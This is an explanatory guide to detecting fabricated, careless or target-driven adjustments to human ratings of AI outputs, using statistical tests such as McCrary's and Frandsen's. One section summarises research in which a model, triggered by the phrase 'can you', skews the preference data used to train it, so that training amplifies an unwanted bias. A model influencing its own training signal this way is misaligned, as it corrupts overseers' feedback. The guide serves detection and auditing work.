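# Detecting adjusted or fabricated human ratings in AI feedback and evaluation data

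## Human ratings in AI development and the ways they can be false

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs. A person may read two chatbot answers and pick the better one, score a single answer from 1 to 5, or decide whether an attempt to make the system misbehave has worked. A *rating* is any recorded human judgement of an AI output. Developers use ratings to train models and to compare one version with the next. Buyers and certifiers can use them to decide whether a product passes.

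Most of those decisions rest on more than one rating. Somebody averages a *batch*, a set of ratings delivered together, such as one vendor's weekly delivery. They compare the result with a *target*, the average or rate that the batch must reach before anyone accepts it, pays for it or certifies it. When money or a launch date depends on that comparison, people between the rater and the decision may have a reason to change or drop a few ratings, or invent some. People face the same temptation in surveys, examinations and scientific research, and most methods for detecting it come from those fields.

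### From the rater's screen to the decision

A *preference pair* is two AI outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe closely related work by contractors for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of generated answers. What the rater enters depends on the interface. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) shows a five-point scale from a strong preference for answer A, through a tie, to a strong preference for answer B, and an eight-point scale with no tie option.

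Suppose the rater enters 6 on the eight-point scale, a moderate preference for B, and the rating platform stores it. This first stored form, before any export or editing, is the *raw record*. To be of much use to an auditor, it should also include the rater's identifier, the time, and the outputs exactly as the rater saw them.

Other people then handle the rating. In *Cheems* (2025), a project that built Chinese-language preference data, two annotators judge each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss cases where they differ to agree on what the guidelines require. Disputes they cannot settle go to a data delivery team, then to a data operations team, and finally to the developers of the algorithm. A rating can change for a good reason at any of these stages.

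The vendor then exports a file to the client, which can hold much less than the raw record. Lambert notes that developers reduce even an eight-point preference to a binary signal before training, so the 6 becomes "B", the same as an 8. Deliveries arrive in weekly batches, and a typical contract runs for about six weeks. Clients expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Lambert also says that data companies repeatedly did not deliver what the contract promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action, though he does not accuse them of falsifying ratings.

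The client usually uses the pair to help train a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to predict which output people would prefer. Alternatively, an evaluation team counts how often raters preferred the new model's output to the old one's. Scores from 1 to 5 reach the client the same way, and the client averages them. Developers can also turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

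A *red-team label* records whether a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave succeeded. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes how a related kind of label, which marks whether a text is safe, is checked and corrected. Three annotators label the material. The project leads re-examine at least 15% of the items that all three have completed, two or three times a week, and send back corrections with short explanations. The annotators also get at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels. An honest final label may therefore differ from the one first recorded.

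Acceptance tests set a final pass mark that work must reach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one used in collecting a preference dataset. Annotators explained their choices in writing, and reviewers graded each explanation as high, medium or low quality. A queue of work could leave the training phase only when at least 85% of the explanations were graded medium or high. The reviewers included the vendor's own management team, who had an interest in the work moving on. Nothing suggests that they graded dishonestly, and they were grading human explanations rather than AI outputs, but an acceptance test for a chatbot can have the same structure.

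The table sets out the four routes. Its targets are invented examples. The last column is inferred from each party's position and does not list known offenders.

| Rating | Who handles it after the rater | Figure and example target | Who gains if the figure reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Vendor's reviewers and delivery staff, then the client's training or evaluation team | Share of comparisons the new model wins: 55% | The team that built the new model; the vendor, if payment depends on the result |
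| 1-to-5 score | Vendor's reviewers, then the client's evaluation team | Mean score: 4.0 | The vendor or product team whose work the mean measures; raters, if a low mean costs them work |
| Red-team label | Leads who audit labels, then the developer's safety team or an outside assessor | Share of attacks that succeed: below 2% | The developer, although an attacker paid per success gains from a higher rate |
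| Acceptance test | Supplier's staff, reviewers, then the buyer or certifier | Share of outputs that pass: 85% | The supplier, who gets paid or certified; the buyer's project manager, who keeps to schedule |

An outsider who sees only the final figure can rarely reconstruct this chain. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked against human coders, to extract the details of 2,667 human rating tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks, but described the raters' training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used ratings to evaluate models left out more about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that used them to build datasets. The researchers point out that raters may have been trained or checked even when a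 paper doesn't mention it.

### How many people rate each output

Most researchers use only one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). They usually then take a majority vote, which erases the difference between a narrow result and a unanimous one. Some panels are larger. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, 9 to 19 people judged each pair of images.

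*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations based on five real datasets to compare rating more items with using more raters per item. For every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total, and often far fewer, could give a repeatable comparison of two models on at least one measure, but this nearly always required more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) had already found that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. It also noted that very few public datasets include both many items and every individual response.

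The number of raters required per item rises again when the analysis allows for raters' personal habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number rose from 9 to 20 for a set of comments rated for toxicity, and from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety.

Small panels also make tampering easier. One altered vote reverses the majority when three raters split two to one, but it takes three altered votes when fifteen raters split ten to five.

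### Adjusted, fabricated, careless and honestly different ratings

An *adjusted rating* is a real rating that someone changed or selectively removed because of its effect on the result. Suppose a batch of 400 scores averages 3.97 against a target of 4.0. A manager could bring the average to exactly 4.0 by changing twelve 3s to 4s or by deleting four 1s. Correcting a mistake is not adjustment in this sense, even though it leaves the same kind of edit in the file. This covers a rater who corrects a misclick and an annotator in the *Aegis2.0* project who uses the day between batches to fix errors.

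A *fabricated rating* is one recorded as a person's judgement although that person never made it. A rater fabricates a rating by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice as their own, and a coordinator does so by filling in missing rows under a rater's name. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats raters' use of chatbots as a growing threat to crowdsourced feedback, but allows that AI-assisted answers are sometimes more accurate than human ones. The objection to fabricated ratings is that they don't record what people think, which is what the client asked for.

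A *careless rating* comes from a real rater who did not attend to the task, such as someone who clicks the left-hand answer fifty times without reading. Such ratings can be common. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a deliberately simple and visible attention check, despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) kept 480,412 of 1,149,144 ratings after excluding raters who failed its checks.

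Raters can honestly disagree. One person may give a blunt answer a 5 for directness, while another gives it a 2 for rudeness. Both ratings are genuine, and a reviewer who "corrects" either one destroys information.

These differences affect what an investigator should expect to see. Adjustment moves results towards a target and leaves a gap between the raw record and the export, if someone kept the raw record. Carelessness usually has no connection with the target. Random clicking, for example, moves a preference rate towards one half, whether that is above or below the pass mark. Fabrication may or may not be aimed at the target. A coordinator who invents rows can choose values that meet it, but a rater who uses a chatbot to save time may not know that a target exists.

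Public reports document fabricated and careless work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported dismissals of contractors who had used AI for their tasks, and quoted another who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A brief search of public reports up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone altering AI ratings to reach a target average. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because outsiders seldom see raw records.

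### Honest ratings of outputs that the model has skewed

A dataset can mislead even when every rating in it is honest, because the model being trained often writes the outputs that raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, calls this problem *alignment tampering*. It occurs when a model influences the preference data used to train it, which it can do without access to the ratings, and training reinforces behaviour nobody wanted as a result.

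In their example, a model is equally likely to give a helpful answer that keeps mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that doesn't mention it. Raters choose the helpful answers, but their labels don't record why, so a reward model trained on those labels can learn to favour the word as well as the quality. Further training against that reward model then produces better answers that also mention "AI" more often.

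To test this, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to behave this way when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had another model, GPT-4.1, rank them in place of human raters, and paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not; the reverse was true in 0.12%. In a survey of people, the corresponding figures were 36.05% and 1.31%, so the pattern did not depend on using a model as the judge. When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model gave the higher score to the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. After further training by either of two standard methods, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to nearly all.

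The effect depends on the link between quality and bias, because the amplification disappeared when Hahm and colleagues made biased and unbiased answers similar in quality. They built in that link deliberately, so the experiment shows what such a link causes, but not how often one arises in ordinary development. This matters to an auditor of ratings because the raw record, the export and the average would all match, and real people would have made every judgement. Any trace would be in the outputs, which is why the researchers' proposed detection method looks for good biased answers alongside poor unbiased ones.

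### Sampling error, p-values and power

Suppose a contract requires batches of 400 scores to average at least 4.0, and the true average, the figure an endless supply of honest ratings would settle on, is 3.95. The averages of honest batches will scatter around 3.95 because each batch contains only some of the possible ratings. This scatter is called *sampling error*. If individual scores have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of one point, the typical error of a batch average is 1/√400, or 0.05. About one honest batch in six will then reach 4.0 by chance. A batch four times as large would halve the typical error.

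The formula is valid only if ratings are independent, and often they are not, because one strict rater may score fifty items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that overall variation increases when separate groups of raters work on separate batches. Many vendors are likely to organise the work this way. Weekly averages of genuine ratings can therefore vary more than the formula predicts.

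A *null hypothesis* is the ordinary explanation that a test tries to rule out. In AI evaluation, it is usually that two models perform equally well. Homan and colleagues reject it when the observed result would be less than 5% likely if the models did perform equally well. In a search for tampering, the null hypothesis is a specific description of what honest ratings would look like.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a vendor passes in 17 weeks out of 20. If its true average were exactly on the target, it would have about a 50% chance of passing each week, and the probability of 17 or more passes would be about 0.0013. This small p-value is strong evidence that the true average isn't exactly on the target, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. An honest vendor with a true average of 4.05,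 above the target, would pass about 84% of the time, so 17 passes out of 20 would be expected. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the vendor is honest.

A *false positive* is an honest batch or rater that a test flags as suspicious. A test at the 5% level will flag about ten of 200 honest raters.

*Power* is the probability that a test flags a case when there is something to find. Suppose someone raises twenty of the 400 scores in the contract by one point each, which lifts the expected average from 3.95 to 4.0. Even an investigator who knew the honest average and tested for an increase at the 5% level would catch this only about 26% of the time. With 1,600 scores and the same proportion altered, the chance rises to about 64%. A clean result from the smaller batch is therefore weak evidence that nobody altered its scores.

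## When cleaning ratings becomes adjusting them

An investigator who compares the raw record with the exported file will often find differences. The usual explanation is that somebody *cleaned* the data by removing or correcting ratings that did not record a real judgement, such as duplicates or the answers of a rater who failed an attention check. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) counted the quality controls reported in papers that introduced datasets. Among the papers that used human annotators, 15% reported filtering the data, 13% removing annotators from the project and 9% filtering on agreement between annotators. The true shares are probably higher, because the survey counted only what the papers disclosed.

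A changed file therefore proves little by itself, because the difference between cleaning and adjusting depends on why somebody picked those ratings. Deleting an inattentive rater's scores is cleaning, but a manager who looks for inattentive raters only among those who gave low scores is adjusting the result, even if every deleted rating was careless. Asking for second opinions only where a score is inconveniently low is also adjustment, even though real people supply all the new scores. Since people seldom write down their motives, an auditor has to judge the procedure instead.

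### Four tests of legitimate cleaning

An auditor can ask four questions about any removal or correction:

1. Did the project fix the rule before anyone knew the result?
2. Did the person who applied the rule work without seeing its effect on the average?
3. Does the rule apply equally to high and low ratings?
4. Did the project keep the original values?

Clinical researchers and experimental scientists use similar safeguards. The case for using them on AI ratings is based mainly on argument, though some evidence from AI ratings is relevant.

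Fixing the rule in advance matters because there are many reasonable ways to clean a file. A team might drop very fast answers, raters who failed one check, raters who failed two, or the first ten items of every session. Suppose a batch of 400 scores averages 3.98 against a target of 4.0, with a standard deviation of one point. A rule that removes a tenth of the scores without regard to their values has roughly a one in eight chance of raising the average to 4.0. Someone who tries ten such rules has roughly a three in four chance of finding one that reaches the target, and may then sincerely defend it.

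Teams discover some faults only after the data arrive. Suppose the interface swapped answers A and B for two days. Nobody would have written an exclusion rule for that in advance, but it would be foolish to keep ratings known to be wrong. A rule added later is defensible if the team defines it by the fault rather than by the scores, applies it to every affected rating, and reports the average with and without those ratings. It still deserves more scrutiny than one written in advance, because people look harder for faults when a batch has failed.

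Hiding the average matters because many cleaning decisions need judgement. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a three-word explanation is careless or merely brief may lean one way without noticing if they know that the batch is just short of its target. But the people who understand the data best usually know the results, and a small vendor may have nobody else to do the work. Reviewers can also guess, without seeing the average, that a vendor would rather lose a 1 than a 5. When a fault can be identified without the score, as with response times, the project can hide the scores as well or let a script apply the rule.

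Careless raters produce undeserved 5s as well as undeserved 1s, so removing only the undeserved 1s pushes the average up even if each removal is justified. Some faults, however, affect only one end of the scale. If the software stores a skipped question as a 1, correct cleaning removes only 1s. An auditor should therefore ask whether the same fault in a high score would have been treated the same way, and not expect the removals to balance. A safety team may also have good reason to re-examine only the answers labelled safe, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. But the resulting rate of unsafe answers is a poor estimate of what a full second round would have found.

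If the original values survive, anyone who doubts a rule can undo it and recalculate the average, but they often don't survive. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, needed datasets that still contained the answers of raters identified as spammers. They considered 22 datasets and asked authors for unfiltered versions, but found only two that were available and met their needs. Nothing suggests that the other teams were hiding anything, so a missing original is weak evidence of tampering. There can also be a good reason to delete an original, such as a rater's right to have personal data erased. Keeping the originals lets others check the changes made to the copy, but it doesn't justify those changes.

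### Dropping inconsistent raters

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI ratings change when raters who contradict themselves are removed. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that relies on such ratings. The paper reanalyses two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They were judging requests to an AI system rather than its outputs, but the method would work for either.

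In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion to report. Such gaps appeared in 19.9% of similar pairs in the main analysis of PRISM and 54.9% in an appendix that used a far larger pool, so the rate depends on which pairs one counts.

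PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so it compares prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs it treats as equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently.

To study what happens when a project filters raters, the researchers used another measure, which they calculated in stages:

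- Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
- For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's scores (the square of the standard deviation).
- They divided it by the average variance of equally large sets of prompts drawn at random from the same person's ratings.

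The researchers called the result the inconsistency ratio. A ratio well below 1 means the rater's scores vary less across prompts on one theme than across a few random prompts, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the spread. They averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters into two groups at the median.

The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half raises the overall mean by less than that gap, by about half of it (6.6 points) if the two groups are equal in size.

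Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small panels. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority verdict, with a score of 50 separating harmful from not harmful. They drew panels from all raters, from the consistent half, and from the inconsistent half. Panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11.

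According to the paper's main text, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. The detailed results do not support that figure. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 28, or about 18.7%, so the published percentage may be the sum of two separate comparisons. Even 11.3% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels, and a small change in the panel can easily change the verdict on such prompts. Some verdicts would probably flip if a project dropped half its raters at random, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

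It is also unclear whether the raters above the median were worse. Li and colleagues had a model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and chose their 150 prompts from that pool, so prompts on the same theme should get different scores. A rater who scores a curious question about lock-picking differently from a burglar's request for instructions will tend to have a higher ratio than one who marks the whole subject as dangerous. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of more valid preferences, but they leave open whether filtering on it would improve a reward model. They also found that the ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so the data give no reason to cut at the median.

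A project could still pass all four tests with this rule by writing the formula down in advance, having a script apply it, using it on strict and lenient raters alike, and keeping the full file. The mean would still rise by 6.6 points out of 100, or about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The tampering in the earlier example, which raised 20 of 400 scores by one point each, moved the average by only 0.05. A defensible exclusion rule can therefore move a result as much as tampering, or more. An auditor cannot infer dishonesty from the size of the shift, and the filtered average a client receives may not be the right one.

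Someone who wanted a lower harm score could find an equally respectable rule. Fleisig and colleagues studied DICES-350, a set of AI-safety ratings in which 123 people labelled the same 350 items. The dataset's quality checks had marked 19 of these raters as spammers. Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers. That finding could justify excluding raters whose scores hardly vary, which might remove some of the people that a rule against inconsistency keeps. If a manager tries both rules and reports the one that gives a passing score, the exclusion is an adjustment, even if the published reason for it is good.

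Fleisig and colleagues also tested how many raters a project can safely remove. They ranked raters by three common methods, which rely on how well a person's labels fit those of others, and removed the lowest scorers. On DICES-350, two of the methods beat removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at roughly 2–4%. In a survey of online workers, no method did better than keeping everyone. Beyond about 5%, all three moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters, often because they removed people who merely disagreed. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) also show that standard models of rater quality can mistake a minority with a consistent view for poor raters. Setting a cap in advance on the share of raters that any rule may remove would limit both the unintended harm from cleaning and the freedom to choose a rule that gives a convenient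 result.

### Second opinions and repeated rounds

A low score is often partly bad luck. The output may have gone to a strict rater, or to an ordinary rater on a bad day, and a new rater will on average give it a score closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The PRISM rater who gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 is an extreme case. If a project sent back only the 10 to be rated again, the score would almost certainly go up.

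Suppose a batch of 400 outputs averages 3.95 and contains 40 scores of 1 or 2. The vendor sends those 40 outputs to new raters, who honestly score them 0.8 points higher on average. The batch now averages 4.03 and passes. If the vendor had sent back all 400, the 5s would have tended to fall and the expected average would have stayed at 3.95. The usual defence is that reviewers have limited time and complaints are concentrated among the low scores. That justifies reviewing low scores first, but it doesn't justify putting the new scores into the average unless the vendor also re-rates a random sample of the other outputs and adjusts the average for what it finds.

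A vendor can also bias the result without selecting individual scores, by rating a whole batch again until it passes. As in the earlier example, a vendor with a true average of 3.95 and a target of 4.0 passes about one time in six. If it may try up to three times and deliver the first batch that passes, its chance rises to about 40%. If it had to pool all three rounds, its chance would fall to about 4%, because the average of a larger sample is less likely to stray that far above the true average. Every rating in the delivered batch is genuine, and the file may match its raw record exactly, but the client never sees the rounds that the vendor rejected. Repeating a round is legitimate when something went wrong with it, provided that the vendor would have discarded a passing round for the same fault.

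### Retraining and pressure on raters

Retraining raters halfway through is sometimes the right response to an unclear guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a cycle in which a project collects some ratings, finds the criteria that people interpret differently, revises the instructions and rates again. The earlier and later scores then follow different standards. If the first 200 average 3.9 and the 200 after retraining average 4.1, the combined 4.0 meets the target but doesn't measure quality under either standard. The project can report the halves separately or re-rate the whole first half under the new instructions. Re-rating only the outputs that had failed would be another case of selective second opinions. The timing also matters, because a vendor that retrains its raters only after weeks with low averages is acting on the result, even if the training itself is sound.

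A manager can raise scores without editing the data by telling raters that they are "too harsh." If raters go back and raise scores they have already given, those are adjusted ratings. If they only score more generously from then on, no recorded rating has changed, so comparing the raw record with the export won't reveal the manager's influence, even though it may raise the average more than any editing would.

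The manager may also be right. Perhaps raters are supposed to take one point off for a clumsy sentence under the guideline and have been taking off two. A fair correction would cite that guideline and include examples of ratings that were too high as well as too low, ideally chosen by someone who does not know the average. It is harder to tell a correction from pressure when the criteria are vaguer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so a manager can more easily present a demand for higher scores as a clarification.

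Repeated items can at least measure the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each person's work should consist of outputs they have already rated, with at least twenty other outputs between the two ratings. They put the cost at \$250 on a \$5,000 job. They propose this to find unreliable raters, but repeats placed before and after an instruction would also show whether the same people had begun to score the same outputs higher. An auditor would still need to read what the manager wrote to decide whether the shift was a correction or the result of pressure.

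## Too many averages just above the pass mark

A client seldom sees what a manager wrote to the raters and may never receive the raw record, but it usually has a list of the averages that a vendor delivered. If somebody has been pushing batches over the target, the list may show *threshold clustering*: too many averages just above the target and too few just below it.

### Why honest averages cross a target smoothly

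In a batch of 200 scores, changing one score by one point moves the average by 0.005, so the possible averages near a target of 4.00 include 3.990, 3.995, 4.000 and 4.005. Whether an honest batch ends at 3.995 or 4.000 depends on one point from one rater, who doesn't know the total of the other 199 scores. With the same one-point standard deviation as before, the typical error of a batch average is about 0.07. An honest vendor whose true average is 3.95 should then get 4.000 about 95% as often as 3.995, with no jump in frequency at the target.

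A manager who adjusts ratings knows the target. If the target is 4.0 and a batch of 200 ratings averages 3.98, the batch is four points short, and changing four 3s to 4s moves it to exactly 4.000. A batch of the same size at 3.70 is sixty points short, so the manager will probably leave it alone. After enough weeks, the list has too few averages just below the target and too many at or just above it. The changes also distort the scores inside each adjusted batch, which gives an auditor separate evidence.

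### Counting the near misses

Suppose a vendor has delivered many batches of 200. Two have averages between 3.95 and 3.995, and fourteen have averages between 4.00 and 4.045. Each range contains ten possible averages. If each of these sixteen batches were equally likely to fall in either range, the number in the upper range would behave like the number of heads in sixteen tosses of a fair coin. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of tosses, 120 have fourteen heads, 16 have fifteen and one has sixteen, so the probability of fourteen or more is 137/65,536, or about 0.002. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a guide for researchers, uses the same calculation to check for manipulation around a cutoff.

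The weak point is the assumption that an honest batch's average is equally likely to fall just above or just below the target. This is fair if the vendor's true average is close to the target, but a better vendor will have more averages just above it than just below. For three true averages, the table gives the share of honest batches in each window and the chance that at least fourteen of sixteen batches near the target would be on the passing side.

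| True average | 3.95–3.995 | 4.00–4.045 | 4.05–4.095 | Chance of 14 or more passes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 26% | 26% | 17% | 0.002 |
| 4.05 | 16% | 26% | 26% | 0.03 |
| 4.10 | 6% | 16% | 26% | 0.15 |

The same fourteen-to-two split would be unremarkable for a vendor whose true average is 4.10, but that vendor should also have about 23 batches in the next window up. If the auditor finds only five there, a high true average is a poor explanation for the split, and the fourteen batches look bunched just above the pass mark.

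Narrower windows make the slope matter less, but they contain fewer batches. An auditor should choose the width before looking at the averages, for the same reason that a project should fix its cleaning rules before it knows the result.

Some acceptance tests set two targets, such as an average of at least 4.0 and a harmful-answer rate below 2%. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the counting method to such cases. The extended method selects a fixed number of results closest to the boundary between passing and failing, then checks whether about half lie on each side along each stretch of that boundary.

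### Tests that allow for a slope

Economists have more careful versions of this count. They often compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it, such as students who narrowly won or missed a scholarship, as though chance had sorted them. The comparison fails if people can choose their side. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007), a working paper that became a standard journal article in 2008, McCrary gives the example of a doctor who plans to treat everyone in waiting room A and nobody in waiting room B. If the patients find out, they will crowd into room A.

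McCrary's test measures that crowding. Applied to batch averages, it has four steps:

1. Sort the averages into narrow bins, none of which straddles the target, and draw a histogram.
2. Fit a straight line to the heights of the bins on each side separately. Give the bins nearest the target the most weight and ignore those beyond a chosen distance *h*, the bandwidth.
3. Find the height of each line at the target. Call the height on the failing side *f*₋ and the height on the passing side *f*₊.
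4. Calculate the jump, θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋, and divide it by its standard error.

A θ of zero means no jump, and a θ of 0.69 means that the curve is twice as high on the passing side. With *n* batches in all, the standard error is approximately

√[ (1/*nh*) × (24/5) × (1/*f*₊ + 1/*f*₋) ].

A jump of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

McCrary tried the test on close elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody should be able to control the result to within a few votes. The estimated jump at a tie was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, which is consistent with no jump.

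The worked example has too few batches for this method. If we treat the curve as flat on each side, at a height of fourteen batches per window above the target and two below, and use a bandwidth of 0.05, the jump is 1.95, a sevenfold difference. Its standard error is 1.66, so it isn't significant. The result differs from the coin-toss result largely because this method estimates a slope instead of assuming that there is none. With the same proportions, an auditor would need about 45 batches in the two windows for a significant result. Even that may be too few for the formula, which is an approximation for large samples. In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 observations, tests at the 5% level raised false alarms about 4% to 7% of the time. A vendor that delivers one batch a week would take 19 years to produce 1,000, so an auditor would probably have to pool batches from several vendors.

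Bin width made little difference in those simulations. The bandwidth matters much more, and McCrary prefers to choose it by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide. That leaves the analyst some freedom, so an auditor should report the results for several bandwidths.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma removed the need for bins in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018). Their method starts with the cumulative curve, which gives the share of batches at or below each average. The curve is steeper where averages are more common. The method fits a polynomial to the curve on each side of the target and compares the two slopes at the target. The analyst must still choose a bandwidth.

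Both tests can work poorly when tampering is very thorough. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) points out that extreme manipulation can leave very few observations near the cutoff, which makes the estimate there less reliable. If a vendor raised every average that fell just short of the pass mark, there would be almost no data for estimating the height of the distribution on the failing side. An auditor should therefore look at the histogram as well as the p-value.

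Both methods also treat the averages as continuous, although the average of a batch of 200 can take only ten values in each window. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) observe in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* that discrete scores are the usual case in practice. In *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, Frandsen (2017) designed a test for such scores that uses only the number of results exactly at the threshold and at the two neighbouring values. If the three frequencies lie on a straight line, the middle one is the average of the other two, so it should account for one third of their total.

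Suppose that, in the example, no batch averaged 3.995, seven averaged 4.000 and two averaged 4.005. The chance of seven or more of the nine falling on the middle value is 163/19,683, or about 0.008. The frequencies of genuine averages can curve a little, and *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, the software for the test, lets the user allow for this with a number *K*. Setting *K* to 0.1 allows the middle value to be up to 10% more or less common than the average of its neighbours, which raises the chance of seven or more to at most 0.012. This allowance is generous, because ordinary sampling error in batches of 200 produces a difference of only about 0.25% at the peak.

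Frandsen applied the test to votes on whether workplaces should have a union. In close elections, the tallies suggested manipulation in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees these votes, and in favour of unions otherwise.

Pooling averages from batches of different sizes can create a false spike at the pass mark. A batch of any size can average exactly 4, but only a batch whose size is a multiple of 200 can average exactly 4.005. If an auditor pools averages from batches of 180, 190 and 200 ratings, 4.000 will be unusually common even when everyone is honest. The auditor can avoid this by recording how many points each batch's total is above or below the total it needed to pass. With a pass mark of 4, a batch of 190 needs 760 points, so a total of 763 is recorded as +3.

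### The New York Regents examinations

The closest well-measured case of graders moving scores over a pass mark comes from New York's Regents Examinations, which students take to graduate from high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. For years, teachers graded their own school's exams, including essays and other answers that required judgement. Schools also had to score maths and science exams a second time if the first score fell between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54.

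Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1,629,910 exams taken by 514,632 New York City students between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. They used a *bunching estimator*, which measures how many results were moved across a cutoff as well as whether the counts jump there. They counted the exams at each score and marked out a range around each cutoff where teachers might have changed the result. Then they fitted a smooth curve, a sixth-degree polynomial, to the counts outside those ranges and used it to predict the counts inside. The shortfall below the cutoff and the excess at or above it each estimate the number of exams that teachers pushed over the cutoff, so the researchers averaged the two.

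In the batch example, a curve fitted to the rest of the vendor's averages might predict eight batches in each window. The lower window would then have six too few and the upper window six too many. This would suggest that somebody had lifted six of eight near misses, but the estimate would be very uncertain with so few batches.

Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers in New York had inflated 5.7% of all exams, and about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short of passing. Andrews (2016) reported that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and fourteen times as likely in history.

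Honest rescoring of near misses, which the rules required for some subjects, does not seem to explain this. Correcting random errors would move some scores down as well as up, leaving extra exams below the rescored range too, but Dee and colleagues found a smooth distribution just below 50. In maths and science, where teachers could usually add exactly the points needed, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one essay point was typically worth four points on the final scale, so ordinary corrections would have raised some exams from 60 to 64 and partly filled the gap at 64. If anything, the gap there was larger. The researchers add that correcting only unfavourable errors, and only until the student passed, would itself be manipulation.

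They also checked whether New York's tests or students could produce the spikes on their own. Younger pupils in the city took tests with similarly important cutoffs, but the state graded those tests centrally, and the scores were distributed smoothly across the pass mark.

After newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short. In 2012, some schools began sending exams to central sites where teachers from other schools graded them, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools did so. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below the 65 cutoff that teachers raised.

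| June exams | Schools that moved to central grading in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central grading in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

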